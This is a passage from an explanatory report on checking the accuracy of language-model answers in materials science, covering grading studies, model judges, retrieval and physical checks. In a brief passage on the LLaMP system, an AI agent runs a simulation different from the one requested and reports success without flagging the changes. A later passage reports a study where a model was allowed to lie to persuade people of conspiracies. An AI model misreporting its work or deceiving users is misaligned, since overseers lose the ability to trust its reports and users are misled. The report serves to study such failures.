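| ChatGPT | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0002 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0003 | 0.036 |
| Claude | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gemini | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0007 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the two systems given selected papers outperformed the others, particularly in giving complete and well-supported answers. Their p-values support this for NotebookLM but not for the custom system. The custom system trailed NotebookLM on evidence by much more than ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini did, so it apparently scored below all three. It did not differ significantly from any of the four web systems on completeness.

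NotebookLM may also have led the others in balance partly because its instructions told it to summarise the major points of view. The paper rates it marginally more succinct than the others, but Venugopalan and Kim, two of the paper's authors, call it the least succinct in a later article for Google, *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (2026).

The specialists were surprised by how competent the systems were. All six gave satisfactory answers to a question about the doping level at which one cuprate's electronic structure changes. The weaknesses appeared in questions that required judgement about the literature:

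- **Matching words instead of ideas.** The specialists listed ten kinds of evidence for a quantum critical point, a phase change at absolute zero that might explain much of the cuprates' behaviour. Even the best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers that didn't use the term, including some in the collection.
- **Outdated claims.** An answer cited early evidence that electron pairs in some cuprates have the same symmetry in all directions, without mentioning later work that had overturned it.
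- **Poor sources.** Some citations were about other materials. The web systems also cited popular articles, and sometimes presented speculation as accepted science.
- **Little use of graphs.** The systems relied on captions and the authors' descriptions. None that could show images found the measurement that shows how surprisingly wide a vortex in a cuprate is, about 100 Å.

The specialists also marked as false NotebookLM's claim that neutron scattering had helped to show the symmetry of the electron pairs in a lanthanum cuprate. They objected that neutron scattering doesn't probe this symmetry and that none of the cited papers mention the technique. The objection about the papers is stronger, because some physicists treat certain neutron results as indirect evidence of pairing symmetry. The example suggests also checking whether the experimental method behind any claim can measure the property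 at all.

Guo and colleagues warn that the answers tended to sound authoritative, so even small inaccuracies could mislead non-experts. The specialists noticed that newer models handled text better but still had trouble finding the right graphs.

### Grading answers about thin films

*Benchmarking large language models for materials synthesis* (Yanguas-Gil, Dearing and colleagues, 2024) presents *ALDbench*, a set of 70 open-ended questions about atomic layer deposition. Chipmakers use this method to build films in very thin steps by exposing a surface to one reactive gas and then another. The choice of gases determines whether a film grows. Six of the researchers wrote the questions, and seven graded GPT-4o's answers from 1 to 5, producing 236 reviews.

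| Criterion | Average score | Answers with at least one score of 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.7 | 36% |
| Specificity | 3.6 | 41% |
| Relevance | 3.7 | 40% |
| Accuracy | 3.9 | 26% |

Accuracy had the highest average score of the four, so graders more often marked answers down for being vague or beside the point than for being false. GPT-4o often gave a wide range where a specialist would expect a single number, such as how much zinc oxide grows in each cycle. It also listed gases as though any pair would work together.

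The graders found at least five suspected hallucinations. When asked how to grow magnesium fluoride, GPT-4o correctly suggested two fluorine sources but added NF₃ and SF₆, for which the researchers found no published process. For cobalt oxide, it suggested cobalt nitrate, which also had no known precedent. The hallucinations are only suspected because a failed search doesn't prove that a process is impossible or that nobody has tried it.

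Yanguas-Gil and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the fluorine error. SF₆ plasmas are used to grow aluminium fluoride and lithium fluoride, and NF₃ appears in papers about etching films. GPT-4o seems to have applied a real association to the wrong material or process.

Graders scored answers to highly specific questions lower for accuracy, giving a 4 or 5 in 61% of reviews, compared with 78% for less specific questions. These figures assume that the published table has its labels swapped. As printed, it would mean that most answers scored 3 or less for accuracy, which doesn't fit an average of 3.9. The difficulty of the question had no significant effect on accuracy. The answer to an easy question about an exact value may therefore need more checking than the answer to a hard question about general principles.

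GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones did better on a related test. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reports results on 30 tasks in which models had to work out which gases would grow a requested film. GPT-4o scored 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.96 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.93 for both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Models still tended to do worse on rarely published processes and counter-intuitive chemistry, such as using a typical oxidant to grow a pure metal. The same weakness with exceptions appeared in the experiment on policy questions.

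### The cost of expert checking

In ten two-hour sessions held by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists checked 120 answers about their own papers, spending about ten minutes on each. At that rate, one person would need about 290 hours to check one model's answers to all 1,757 MSQA questions. The scientists also found the 34-question checklist tiring, so a longer list would not necessarily catch more errors.

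Expert grading also lags behind the release of new models. Guo and colleagues call their evaluation laborious and expensive, and acknowledge that it was out of date before they published it. Yanguas-Gil notes that the need for human graders limits how widely researchers can run tests such as ALDbench.

Even writing the questions can take so long that models improve substantially before the test is finished. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test for which physicists contributed unpublished results, so that models could not have seen the answers. In preliminary results in September 2026, leading models solved about 60% of the problems. By the time the full set was finished, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%.

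People can use limited time well by focusing on the checks they do best. Martin-Boyle and colleagues propose that software check whether citations, page numbers and symbols match the sources, while people judge whether an answer misses the point or misstates the science.

### When graders disagree

Two specialists can read the same answer and grade it differently. In ALDbench, individual graders' average scores for overall quality ranged from 3.2 to 4.1. Some of that range may reflect differences between the answers they read, because each grader was free to review only some of them.

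The low scores are a better test of agreement. Graders gave 34 scores of 1 or 2 for overall quality, spread over 25 answers. If the reviews were spread evenly across answers, the low scores would have fallen on about ten answers had the graders agreed completely, and on about 28 had the scores been assigned at random. The graders therefore seldom agreed on which answers were poor. Reviewers in the Yale physics audit agreed more often, but they had a reference answer and only had to decide why an answer had been marked wrong.

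Some disagreements among specialists are about what a reader needs. In Martin-Boyle's study, some scientists wanted full technical detail, while others found the same level of detail wordy. Some liked it when the system admitted it didn't know, and others found this frustrating.

Other disagreements are about how strictly to read a sentence. If the zirconia paragraph had said that each metal ion has eight oxygen *neighbours* instead of eight oxygen sites, one grader might have accepted it as the standard description of the structure. Another might have pointed out that nearly 4% of the sites are empty at 8% yttria, so the average is 7.7 neighbours. Grading each claim separately at least makes it possible to see what the two disagree about, which a single score for the whole answer does not.

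### When specialists disagree about the science

Checking is hardest when there is no accepted answer to check against. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to map opinion on what causes superconductivity. They started with about 180,000 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year. GPT-5 mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly each paper supported each of nine mechanisms, guided by about 25 examples that specialists had labelled.

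The model found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers, which supported 1.8 mechanisms on average. The map broadly matches the known history of the field. Early papers mostly supported pairing through crystal vibrations, the standard explanation for ordinary superconductors. After the discovery of the cuprates in the 1980s, opinion split among several rival mechanisms, including magnetic fluctuations.

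Cheng and colleagues tested the ratings on 50 papers by rewording the prompts and abstracts, changing the sampling temperature and switching between OpenAI models. The overall pattern held, and changing the model affected the ratings most. This shows the ratings are fairly stable, but models from one developer could share the same mistakes. A stronger test would compare the ratings with those of specialists on papers the model had not seen as examples.

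A map of opinion also depends on how much each paper counts. In one version, Cheng and colleagues gave more weight to papers with many citations and to papers that used recently introduced methods. For superconducting elements such as lead, this moved support away from the well-established explanation, crystal vibrations. They interpret the shift as a sign that new interpretations are emerging, but it could result from the extra weight given to newer methods.

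Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't determine which mechanism is right. It doesn't fully separate findings from authors' interpretations, or distinguish supportive citations from critical ones. They add that even they found it hard to reach complete consensus. A specialist could still use such a map to check whether an answer omits a widely supported view.

Newer tools can still overstate scientific agreement. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, McGuire (2026) had two experts grade summaries that three AI tools had written from 102 articles about a weather pattern. The experts, who didn't know which tool wrote each summary, found them largely accurate, but some contained unsupported claims, misquotations or exaggerated statements of consensus.

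A specialist should treat a statement that scientists agree on something as a separate claim. For example, a model might write, "Physicists agree that magnetic fluctuations pair the electrons in cuprates." Nobody can yet confirm that magnetic fluctuations do this, but a recent review article is enough to show that physicists don't agree on it.

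## Can software catch or prevent the errors?

Software can catch many direction and site errors by comparing an answer with data that didn't come from a language model, such as a measured value or the distances between atoms in a crystal. It does much worse when it only compares one piece of model-generated text with another. Four approaches are in use.

| Approach | What goes in | What comes out |
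|---|---|---|
| Model judge | An answer, usually with a reference answer | A mark |
| Consistency check | Several answers to the same question | A measure of how much they disagree |
| Retrieval | A question, with passages or database entries | A new or revised answer |
| Physical check | A crystal structure or numbers from the answer | A distance, charge, symmetry or energy to compare with the claim |

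### Model judges

Model judges agree with people more often on some tasks than on others. When GPT-4o graded long MSQA answers for Cheung and colleagues, its marks matched those of human experts in 77.38% of cases. In Bajan and Lambard's exam test, it matched manual marking in about 95.5% of cases.

Exam answers are much easier to judge. Most end in a letter or a number, so the judge mainly has to find it and compare it with the key. In MSQA, the judge has to decide whether an explanation makes the same scientific points as a differently worded reference answer, and whether any slip is small enough for "mostly correct". Two people could reasonably disagree about that. The MSQA figure also seems to come from a small sample. It fits 65 matches out of 84, in which case the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 85%.

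A language model used as a grader can agree closely with manual marks and still reject many correct answers. When GPT-4o graded Llama 2 7B's exam answers with a one-sentence prompt, it agreed with the manual marks on 92.5% of them. But it accepted only 85 answers and wrongly rejected another 48, more than a third of the correct answers. Agreement was high because most of Llama 2 7B's answers were wrong. A longer prompt, which set out the grading steps and required an explanation, cut the grading mistakes on these answers from 48 to 15. With that prompt, average agreement across four models was 97.9%.

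Some of the verdicts recorded as the judge's mistakes identified real errors. Llama 2 7B chose the right option in one answer but explained hydrogen bonds backwards, and GPT-4o, the judge, marked the answer "Incorrect". This counted as a mistake because the manual marks depended only on the chosen option, but the verdict is more useful than the manual mark to someone looking for direction errors.

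A cheaper judge can miss plain factual errors. GPT-4o-mini, for example, accepted the MSQA answer that called Li₄SnS₄ an anode material. Li₄SnS₄ is a solid electrolyte, which carries lithium ions between a battery's electrodes and must block electrons, whereas an anode stores lithium and must conduct electrons. Phi-4-mini's score rose from 46% to 92% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a judge that accepts almost every answer will also accept most direction errors.

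Experts sometimes disagree too much to provide a clear standard for a model judge. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, had eight experts score 20 model-written recipes for making materials, spending about 23 minutes on each. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o, gave overall scores that correlated with the experts' consensus at 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. With only 20 recipes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.90. The experts did not reliably agree with each other on whether a laboratory could carry out the procedures.

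Kim, Jeon and colleagues also tried three standard measures of text similarity. All three correlated slightly negatively with the experts' scores, but none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. Similar wording does not reliably show that an answer is correct, because a wrong recipe can differ from the right one by a single digit, such as 300 °C instead of 800 °C.

A capable judge should catch "chromium shrinks the lattice" if the reference answer includes the fact that chromium expands it. If the reference answer covers only ruby's colour, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same mistake. In Han and colleagues' solar-cell test, even Claude Opus 5.5 accepted far more wrong answers without a reference answer than with one.

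One remedy is to list the likely mistakes in advance. *Evidence-grounded large language models guide perovskite solar cell design and optimization* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 800 questions about solar cells that use a perovskite crystal to absorb light. For a question about molecules that coat an interface inside the cell, the listed mistake is assuming that a molecule with a larger dipole (separation of charge) always improves the device more.

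Their scoring is still lenient towards false claims. The formula applies its penalty for unsupported claims only when fewer than 75% of an answer's claims have support. An answer with two unsupported claims out of eight does not incur that penalty, although other parts of its score may fall. Automatic and human scores correlated at 0.707, but this compares 16 averages (four systems on four kinds of question), so it is little evidence of whether the software marks any single answer correctly.

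### Consistency and contradiction checks

A consistency check needs no reference answer. It relies on the idea that a model repeats what it knows and varies when it guesses. Vangala, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *HalluMat*, built such a check for materials science and tried it on 3,269 answers from Llama 2 models. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. The model answers a question several times. The software splits the answers into short statements, looks for contradictions, and measures uncertainty from token probabilities and response entropy.
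2. If the results fall below a threshold, the software searches sources such as Google Scholar and Wikipedia.
3. Another model labels the answer as supported by the evidence, contradicted by it, or neither.
4. The software links similar statements in a graph and treats poorly connected ones as possible contradictions.
5. It combines the results into a reliability score. Above 0.7 counts as factually correct and below 0.5 as a hallucination.

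If a model always says chromium shrinks the lattice, its answers agree, so the first step may not flag them, in which case the software never searches for evidence. The graph could also miss a disagreement, because "chromium expands the lattice" and "chromium contracts the lattice" differ by only one word and the software may link them as similar. The third step is best suited to catching a direction error, but it can do so only if the software has found a passage that gives the right direction.

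Vangala and colleagues also measure how answers change when the question is reworded. Their Paraphrased Hallucination Consistency Score is a standard deviation:

PHCS = √[(1/N) Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)²]

where N is the number of answers, Hᵢ is the hallucination score of answer i and H̄ is the average. Suppose five rewordings ask what chromium does to corundum's lattice, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 3.

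| Five answers | Hallucination scores | PHCS |
|---|---|---|
| All "expands" | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| All "contracts" | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Two "expands", three "contracts" | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 | 0.98 |

A model that is always wrong gets the same PHCS as one that is always right.

Real models can also be consistently wrong. In *LLaMP*, Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) asked several models the same questions five times and scored their consistency from 0 to 1. On formation energies, a specialised model called Darwin scored 0.997, although its average error was 2.2 electronvolts (eV). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.979 with an average error of 294 eV. An error that large suggests it answered in kilojoules per mole, the usual unit in chemistry, instead of eV in every run.

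HalluMat's best-known result is a 30% reduction in hallucinations, but Vangala and colleagues never derive this figure. They describe it variously as a lower hallucination rate, better detection and better factual reliability. The only comparison they publish is between the labels that existing detection methods and their own pipeline automatically assign to the same answers. Changing an answer's label from "high" to "medium" doesn't remove any false statements from it. To show a reduction, people would have to count the false statements in answers before and after correction.

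The first set of labels is doubtful too, because it depends on how similar each answer is to the reference answer, as measured with BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. A correct answer in different words can therefore score as a hallucination, and a direction error can score almost perfectly. In the dataset, 72% of the answers are labeled high in hallucination and less than 2% are labeled low.

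Vangala and colleagues also report an accuracy of 82.2%, a precision of 71.2% (the share of flagged answers that belonged in the target class) and a recall of 62.0% (the share of the target class that the pipeline flagged). If the pipeline sorted answers into two classes, the target class made up about 28% of the answers, which matches the share not labelled high. The 62% may therefore be the share of acceptable answers the pipeline recognised, not the share of hallucinations it caught.

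### Retrieval from papers

Retrieval can prevent errors by giving the model the relevant passage before it answers. In *Domain-specific ChatBots for Science using Embeddings*, Yager (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 seven questions, with and without passages from research papers, and marked up the answers.

| | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7 bad or poor | 4 good, 1 fair, 1 partly successful, 1 poor |
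| ChatGPT-4 | 1 good, 5 that admitted not knowing, 1 bad | 5 good or excellent, 1 mixed, 1 bad |

The passages stopped most of GPT-3.5's inventions, such as a false reference for measuring the size of crystal grains. But even with the passages, its answer about grain size included a partly incorrect equation. The standard equation gives grain size as Kλ/(β cos θ), where K is a shape factor, λ is the X-ray wavelength, β is the width of a diffraction peak and θ is its angle. Narrower peaks therefore mean larger grains. GPT-3.5's version left out grain size, so a reader could not have used it to work out even that relationship.

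In one case, the passages made an answer worse. Yager asked which new structures had appeared in thin films of blended block copolymers. Without passages, ChatGPT-4 replied that it had no up-to-date information. With them, it summarised several papers accurately but treated them all as being about blends, so the answer as a whole was wrong. In another answer, ChatGPT-4 found the right laser speed for a processing method but gave a made-up meaning for the method's abbreviation.

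These models are old, but newer ones can also misapply a correct source. In the Yale physics audit, GPT-5.6-Sol took a minus sign from a correct publication and applied it to the wrong quantity.

Chen and colleagues' November 2026 system, OpenPerov Pro, first drafts an answer without sources, then looks for gaps in the draft, retrieves papers and edits only the passages that need them. The researchers compared this method with rewriting the whole answer from the same papers.

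| Change from the draft, 800 questions | At least 5 points better | At least 5 points worse | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer rewritten | 25.75% | 24.38% | +0.22 |
| Local edits | 15.75% | 0.50% | +1.49 |

Rewriting damaged nearly as many answers as it improved, even though the system had retrieved the paper behind the question in 91% of cases.

One edit shows how retrieval could prevent a direction error. In some perovskites, light makes halide ions migrate, which shifts the colour of the material's emitted light towards red. A question described a weaker shift alongside other signs that the ions were still moving. OpenPerov Pro's edit added that drawing charge out of the material can weaken the shift while migration continues, which could keep a reader from concluding that migration had slowed.

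Specialists also graded answers to questions from ten studies published after the system's papers were collected. When the questions included experimental observations, OpenPerov Pro scored 88.2, the same model without retrieval 87.2, and human experts 85.5. Retrieval therefore added only about one point to a model that already answered well without it. Chen and colleagues designed the edits mainly to fill gaps, so a false sentence in the draft could remain if it did not look like a gap.

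### Retrieval from a database

Chiang and colleagues connected language models to the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal properties. In their system, LLaMP, one model divides a request into parts and passes them to assistants that each search one kind of data. On about 800 compounds, GPT-4 alone named the right type of magnetism 48% of the time, and LLaMP did so 98% of the time. The database supplied both LLaMP's evidence and the reference answers, so the comparison mainly tests whether the system can look up an answer and report it.

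LLaMP put an atom at the wrong site even though it had the right crystal structure. Chiang and colleagues asked it to add a lithium atom to silicon at a tetrahedral gap, which has four silicon neighbours. LLaMP put the atom at (½, ½, ½), which is correct if the silicon atoms sit at (0, 0, 0) and (¼, ¼, ¼). But the Materials Project structure has them at (⅛, ⅛, ⅛) and (⅞, ⅞, ⅞), so (½, ½, ½) is a hexagonal gap with six neighbours. The constructed answer about strontium titanate has a similar mistake, because it mixed positions from two descriptions. GPT-3.5 chose the right gap from memory but made the cell 66% too large.

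A system can also mislabel materials it retrieves from a database. In a search for stiff silicon oxides, one of LLaMP's assistants searched by formula instead of by identification number, so the database returned different crystals from the ones requested. The assistant then reported a form of SiO₂ as Si₂O₅. The supervising model noted the mismatch but still named a "stiffest" material. With GPT-3.5 as its language model, LLaMP also labelled 17 of 46 ferrimagnets as ferromagnets.

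An answer that accurately reports a database record can still be wrong if the record is wrong. LLaMP gave bulk moduli of 296 gigapascals (GPa) for iron and 281 GPa for manganese, while GPT-3.5 gave 170 and 120 GPa. GPT-3.5's numbers are the standard measured values, but Chiang and colleagues treated the database's calculated values as correct. Some of the errors they attribute to models without retrieval are therefore differences between calculation and measurement, as with the band gaps that Polat and colleagues checked.

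A database can also give the wrong magnetic ordering. LLaMP classified stable iron phosphate, FePO₄, as ferromagnetic, while GPT-3.5 classified it as antiferromagnetic, meaning that neighbouring magnetic moments point in opposite directions and cancel. Experiments on the common forms of FePO₄ support GPT-3.5's classification. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the database's calculations start from a ferromagnetic arrangement and may miss antiferromagnetic ones.

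### Bond lengths and bond-valence sums

Physical checks need atom positions, so a person or a program first has to convert the answer's text into a structure. The simplest check compares the distance between two ions with the sum of their radii. It can expose errors that retrieval would repeat, such as the faulty database entry for BaLiH₃, which puts barium and hydrogen 2.01 Å apart even though their radii add up to about 3 Å.

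A bond-valence sum combines all of an ion's bond lengths into one number. Each bond contributes

s = exp[(R₀ − R)/b]

where R is the bond's length, R₀ is a tabulated length for that pair of ions and b is usually 0.37 Å. Adding up s over all the neighbours gives V, which should be close to the ion's charge. For strontium titanate, R₀ is 1.815 Å for titanium and oxygen and 2.118 Å for strontium and oxygen.

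| Description | V for titanium (charge 4) | V for strontium (charge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: Ti has 6 oxygens at 1.95 Å, Sr has 12 at 2.76 Å | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Mixed up: Ti has 12 at 2.76 Å, Sr has 6 at 1.95 Å | 0.9 | 9.4 |

The mixed-up description fails this test by a wide margin.

The same sum can also catch an answer that gets the direction of a change wrong. In corundum, aluminium has three oxygens at 1.86 Å and three at 1.97 Å. With an R₀ of 1.651 Å, V is 2.97, close to aluminium's charge of 3. If chromium (R₀ = 1.724 Å) replaces the aluminium and no other atom moves, V rises to 3.62. The bonds are too short for chromium, so the surrounding oxygens have to move outwards. A program with the corundum structure and a table of R₀ values could therefore reject the claim that chromium shrinks the lattice.

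The program could not reject the ruby answer's other error, putting chromium in a tetrahedron, from the sentence alone. Four oxygens at 1.83 Å would also give chromium a V of 3, so a tetrahedron is chemically possible. The program would need corundum's structure to find that the aluminium site has six neighbours.

Bond-valence sums also miss small shifts in atomic position. The 0.1 Å displacement that causes barium titanate's polarisation changes titanium's sum by only about 0.03. The sums are also much less useful for metals, so they would not show which crystal axis carbon lengthens in steel.

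### Symmetry and stability

Symmetry software works out the space group from a cell and its atom positions. It would have caught LLaMP's misplaced lithium, because one lithium atom in a tetrahedral gap of silicon's primitive cell leaves the crystal cubic, but one in a hexagonal gap makes it trigonal. It would not catch the strontium titanate mix-up, because both versions have the same space group.

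Other programs can check whether a set of numbers is physically possible. LLaMP found two records for sodium chloride. One gives a stiffness along the cell edge of 76 GPa, and Chiang and colleagues use this value to show that GPT-3.5's 289 GPa is wrong. But the same record gives a resistance to shear of −3 GPa, and a crystal with a negative value would deform spontaneously. The other record passes this stability check and gives a stiffness of 47 GPa, close to the measured value for table salt, about 49 GPa. GPT-3.5 was wrong either way, but the researchers seem to have compared its answer with a value for the wrong form of the compound.

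### Simulation

Simulation is the most general physical check. To test the claim about ruby, a program can replace some of the aluminium atoms with chromium, let the atoms and the cell settle, and compare the volume before and after. Many of the simulation's errors affect both volumes in the same way, so the direction of the change is often more reliable than either volume. The check is weaker when two effects nearly cancel, or when the program uses a poor model of the forces between atoms.

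A simulation can finish without errors and still give a bad number. LLaMP wrote and ran a program to calculate the bulk modulus of aluminium. It flagged the first result, 3.9 × 10⁻²³ GPa, as absurd, corrected the units and reported 39.2 GPa. That looks reasonable but is only about half the measured value of about 76 GPa, probably because the program used a fast, approximate model of the forces between atoms.

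The simulation may also differ from the one the user requested. Chiang and colleagues asked LLaMP to heat and cool a block of about 100 atoms of lithium tantalate, with a specified method of temperature control. The system built a block of 270 atoms, used a different method and reported that the simulation had completed successfully. A user would have had to read the log to discover these changes.

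Some claims need an experiment to check them. OpenPerov predicted that potassium would work better than sodium in a new molecule for perovskite solar cells, while human experts predicted the opposite. Chen and colleagues made 16 devices with each, and the average efficiency was 26.69% with potassium and 25.24% with sodium. This result supports OpenPerov's prediction for this one choice. It does not confirm the system's explanation that potassium leaves the molecule freer to bind to lead, because other mechanisms could also have raised the efficiency.

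## What happens when someone relies on a wrong answer?

One false claim can spoil work that depends on many claims being right. If each of 20 independent claims has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. With 35 such claims, it falls below half.

Errors in real answers are not independent, because one mistake often produces several false sentences, as in the polysarcosine answer. If the average accuracy stays at 98%, this clustering raises the chance that an answer contains no errors, but answers with errors contain more of them. In every row of this table, answers contain an average of 0.4 errors.

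| How errors fall among the 20 claims | Answers with no errors | Average errors in a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never two in one answer | 60% | 1 |
| Independently | 67% | 1.2 |
| In five groups of four claims that stand or fall together | 90% | 4.2 |
| All 20 claims stand or fall together | 98% | 20 |

Errors also cluster by subject. Suppose 90% of questions are about familiar materials, where each claim is right 99.5% of the time, and 10% are about obscure ones, where each claim is right 84.5% of the time. On average, 98% of claims are still right, and 82% of answers contain no errors. But a researcher who works on obscure materials will mostly see answers about them, and only 3% of those answers are free of errors.

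*Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes this pattern in physics teaching. A chatbot that answers 18 of 21 questions correctly looks competent, but a student who uses it to study a topic it fails on would get wrong guidance every time, in the same confident tone as its correct answers.

### Three users of the same wrong answer

According to the invented answer about zirconia, raising the yttria content from 8% to 12% makes the ceramic conduct better. Conductivity actually peaks near 8%. The three users below are also invented.

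A student copies into revision notes the claim that more dopant always means more conduction. The explanation sounds sensible, so the student has no reason to look it up. A teacher finds the error when marking an exam answer, or nobody finds it if the exam doesn't cover the topic. The student loses a few marks if the error is marked, and may go on believing the claim either way.

In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students most often mentioned faulty citations and invented information, both of which they could check. Flawed reasoning takes expertise to detect and tends to go unnoticed, so students' accounts probably understate how common it is.

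In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), six physics graduate students graded 822 tutoring conversations between students and an AI "peer". Nearly 20% of the conversations contained at least one definitely incorrect statement, and in 11% the AI explained the key concept inaccurately. The conversations had about three turns each, so if errors were independent, roughly 7% of turns contained one.

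A false statement does harm only if the student uses it. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) recorded only 13 cases (4.1%) of inappropriate reliance among early ChatGPT users, compared with 39 failures (12.4%) in which the chatbot had not guided the student. Some students also went wrong after a correct reply, including one who received the right formula for entropy but didn't follow it.

The second user is a battery chemist who needs a zirconia electrolyte for the first time. The chemist knows that yttria creates empty sites that oxygen can move into, so the claim seems plausible. They buy powder with 12% yttria, press it into discs, fire them and measure their conductivity. They will notice the error at that point if they compare the result with a published value or a disc made with 8% yttria. Otherwise they may blame pores or cracks and fire another batch, wasting the powder and perhaps several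 weeks.

Expertise in a neighbouring field can make such an error more convincing, because the specialist recognises the mechanism but doesn't know the exception. The expertise needed to catch an error can be very narrow. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) reports that Claude summarised a paper as proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change and did not look at memory. Illingworth, who co-wrote the paper, caught the error, and writes that nothing in the summary would have revealed it if the paper had been someone else's.

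The third user is an automated workflow. A program queries a model for compositions to try, receives a range of 10% to 14% yttria, and has a laboratory robot make and measure samples across it. Conductivity falls as yttria increases throughout that range, so the 10% sample conducts best. A program that only ranks its samples would report 10% as the optimum, whereas a person might notice that the best result lies at the edge of the range and try lower values. The error is discovered when someone compares that sample with ordinary zirconia containing 8% yttria, after the laboratory has paid for every sample. If the program has also stored 10% as the optimum in a database, other people may already have used that value.

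Workflows that collect data from papers carry a similar risk. *LLM-driven materials knowledge extraction* (2026), a review, warns that a model can attach a correct value to the wrong sample, turn a chemical formula into a plausible but false one, or invent an identifier. It also says that in older systems that worked in stages, a missed caption or misread formula could reach the final database with no later step to correct it. In one study it covers, a system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false entries, was above 99% on text and tables but 85.8% on figures. Repeated runs agreed about 87% of the time.

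Testing a workflow once is not enough if it calls a model online, because the provider can change the model afterwards.

### Why people believe fluent answers

In a 2026 experiment by communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

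The two chatbots differed in both style and accuracy, so equal ratings do not prove that users missed the errors. Users may have noticed some errors and rated the eloquent chatbot lower for them, but higher for its style. Still, their ratings would not have helped anyone choose the accurate chatbot. Style is even less useful for judging a single modern model, whose true and false statements are equally fluent.

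*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports an experiment that varied how conversational a chatbot was. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a health assistant, which then gave them false information. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

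Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a way to verify the answer. One group saw only a small warning icon, one had an optional button and one had to click a button to continue. Nearly half of those who had the option verified the answer. The warning alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Those who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the button may explain only part of the drop.

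A false argument can also leave people trusting AI more. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Both arguments changed beliefs substantially. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported greater trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. The researchers had told the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, so the result doesn't show how persuasive an accidental error is. Later corrections reversed the change in belief, but a battery chemist who had already acted on a wrong answer would still have lost the powder and time used.

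Trust depends on an answer's content as well as its style. *Is That Clear?* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that people rely less on a model that expresses uncertainty in the first person. Explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations. A direction error often comes with an explanation, as in the zirconia answer, which uses a true mechanism to support a false conclusion.

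### How professionals use the answers

Professionals generally say they check a model's answers. In *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most of the software engineers surveyed rejected deploying a model's code without review. But they increasingly consulted a model before documentation or colleagues when they needed information. Participants in *From keywords to semantics* (2025), a study of how people search for data, said they double-checked anything a model found and asked several models the same question in different ways.

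People may not check answers the way they say they do, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues note that little is known about how experts evaluate models' answers in practice. Software engineers can run a model's code and may see an error message if it is wrong, but a reader gets no such warning from a false claim about a crystal.

The most detailed evidence on how experts respond to wrong answers comes from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical texts. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

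| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help therefore corrected almost five answers for each one it spoiled.

When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35%) if at least one did. The second group is small, and its true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more believable for other reasons.

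These results help explain an apparent conflict with earlier research. *Is That Clear?* cites a finding that sources can help people reject wrong answers. A source helps when a reader opens it and finds no support for the claim, but it can mislead when it covers the right subject and seems to support the claim. For the zirconia claim, a paper on how empty sites carry oxygen ions could easily look like support, even if it never compared 8% with 12%.

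A supporting citation is still good evidence that an answer is right. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But physicians who saw a supporting citation often gave up correct answers of their own.

### Documented and plausible harm

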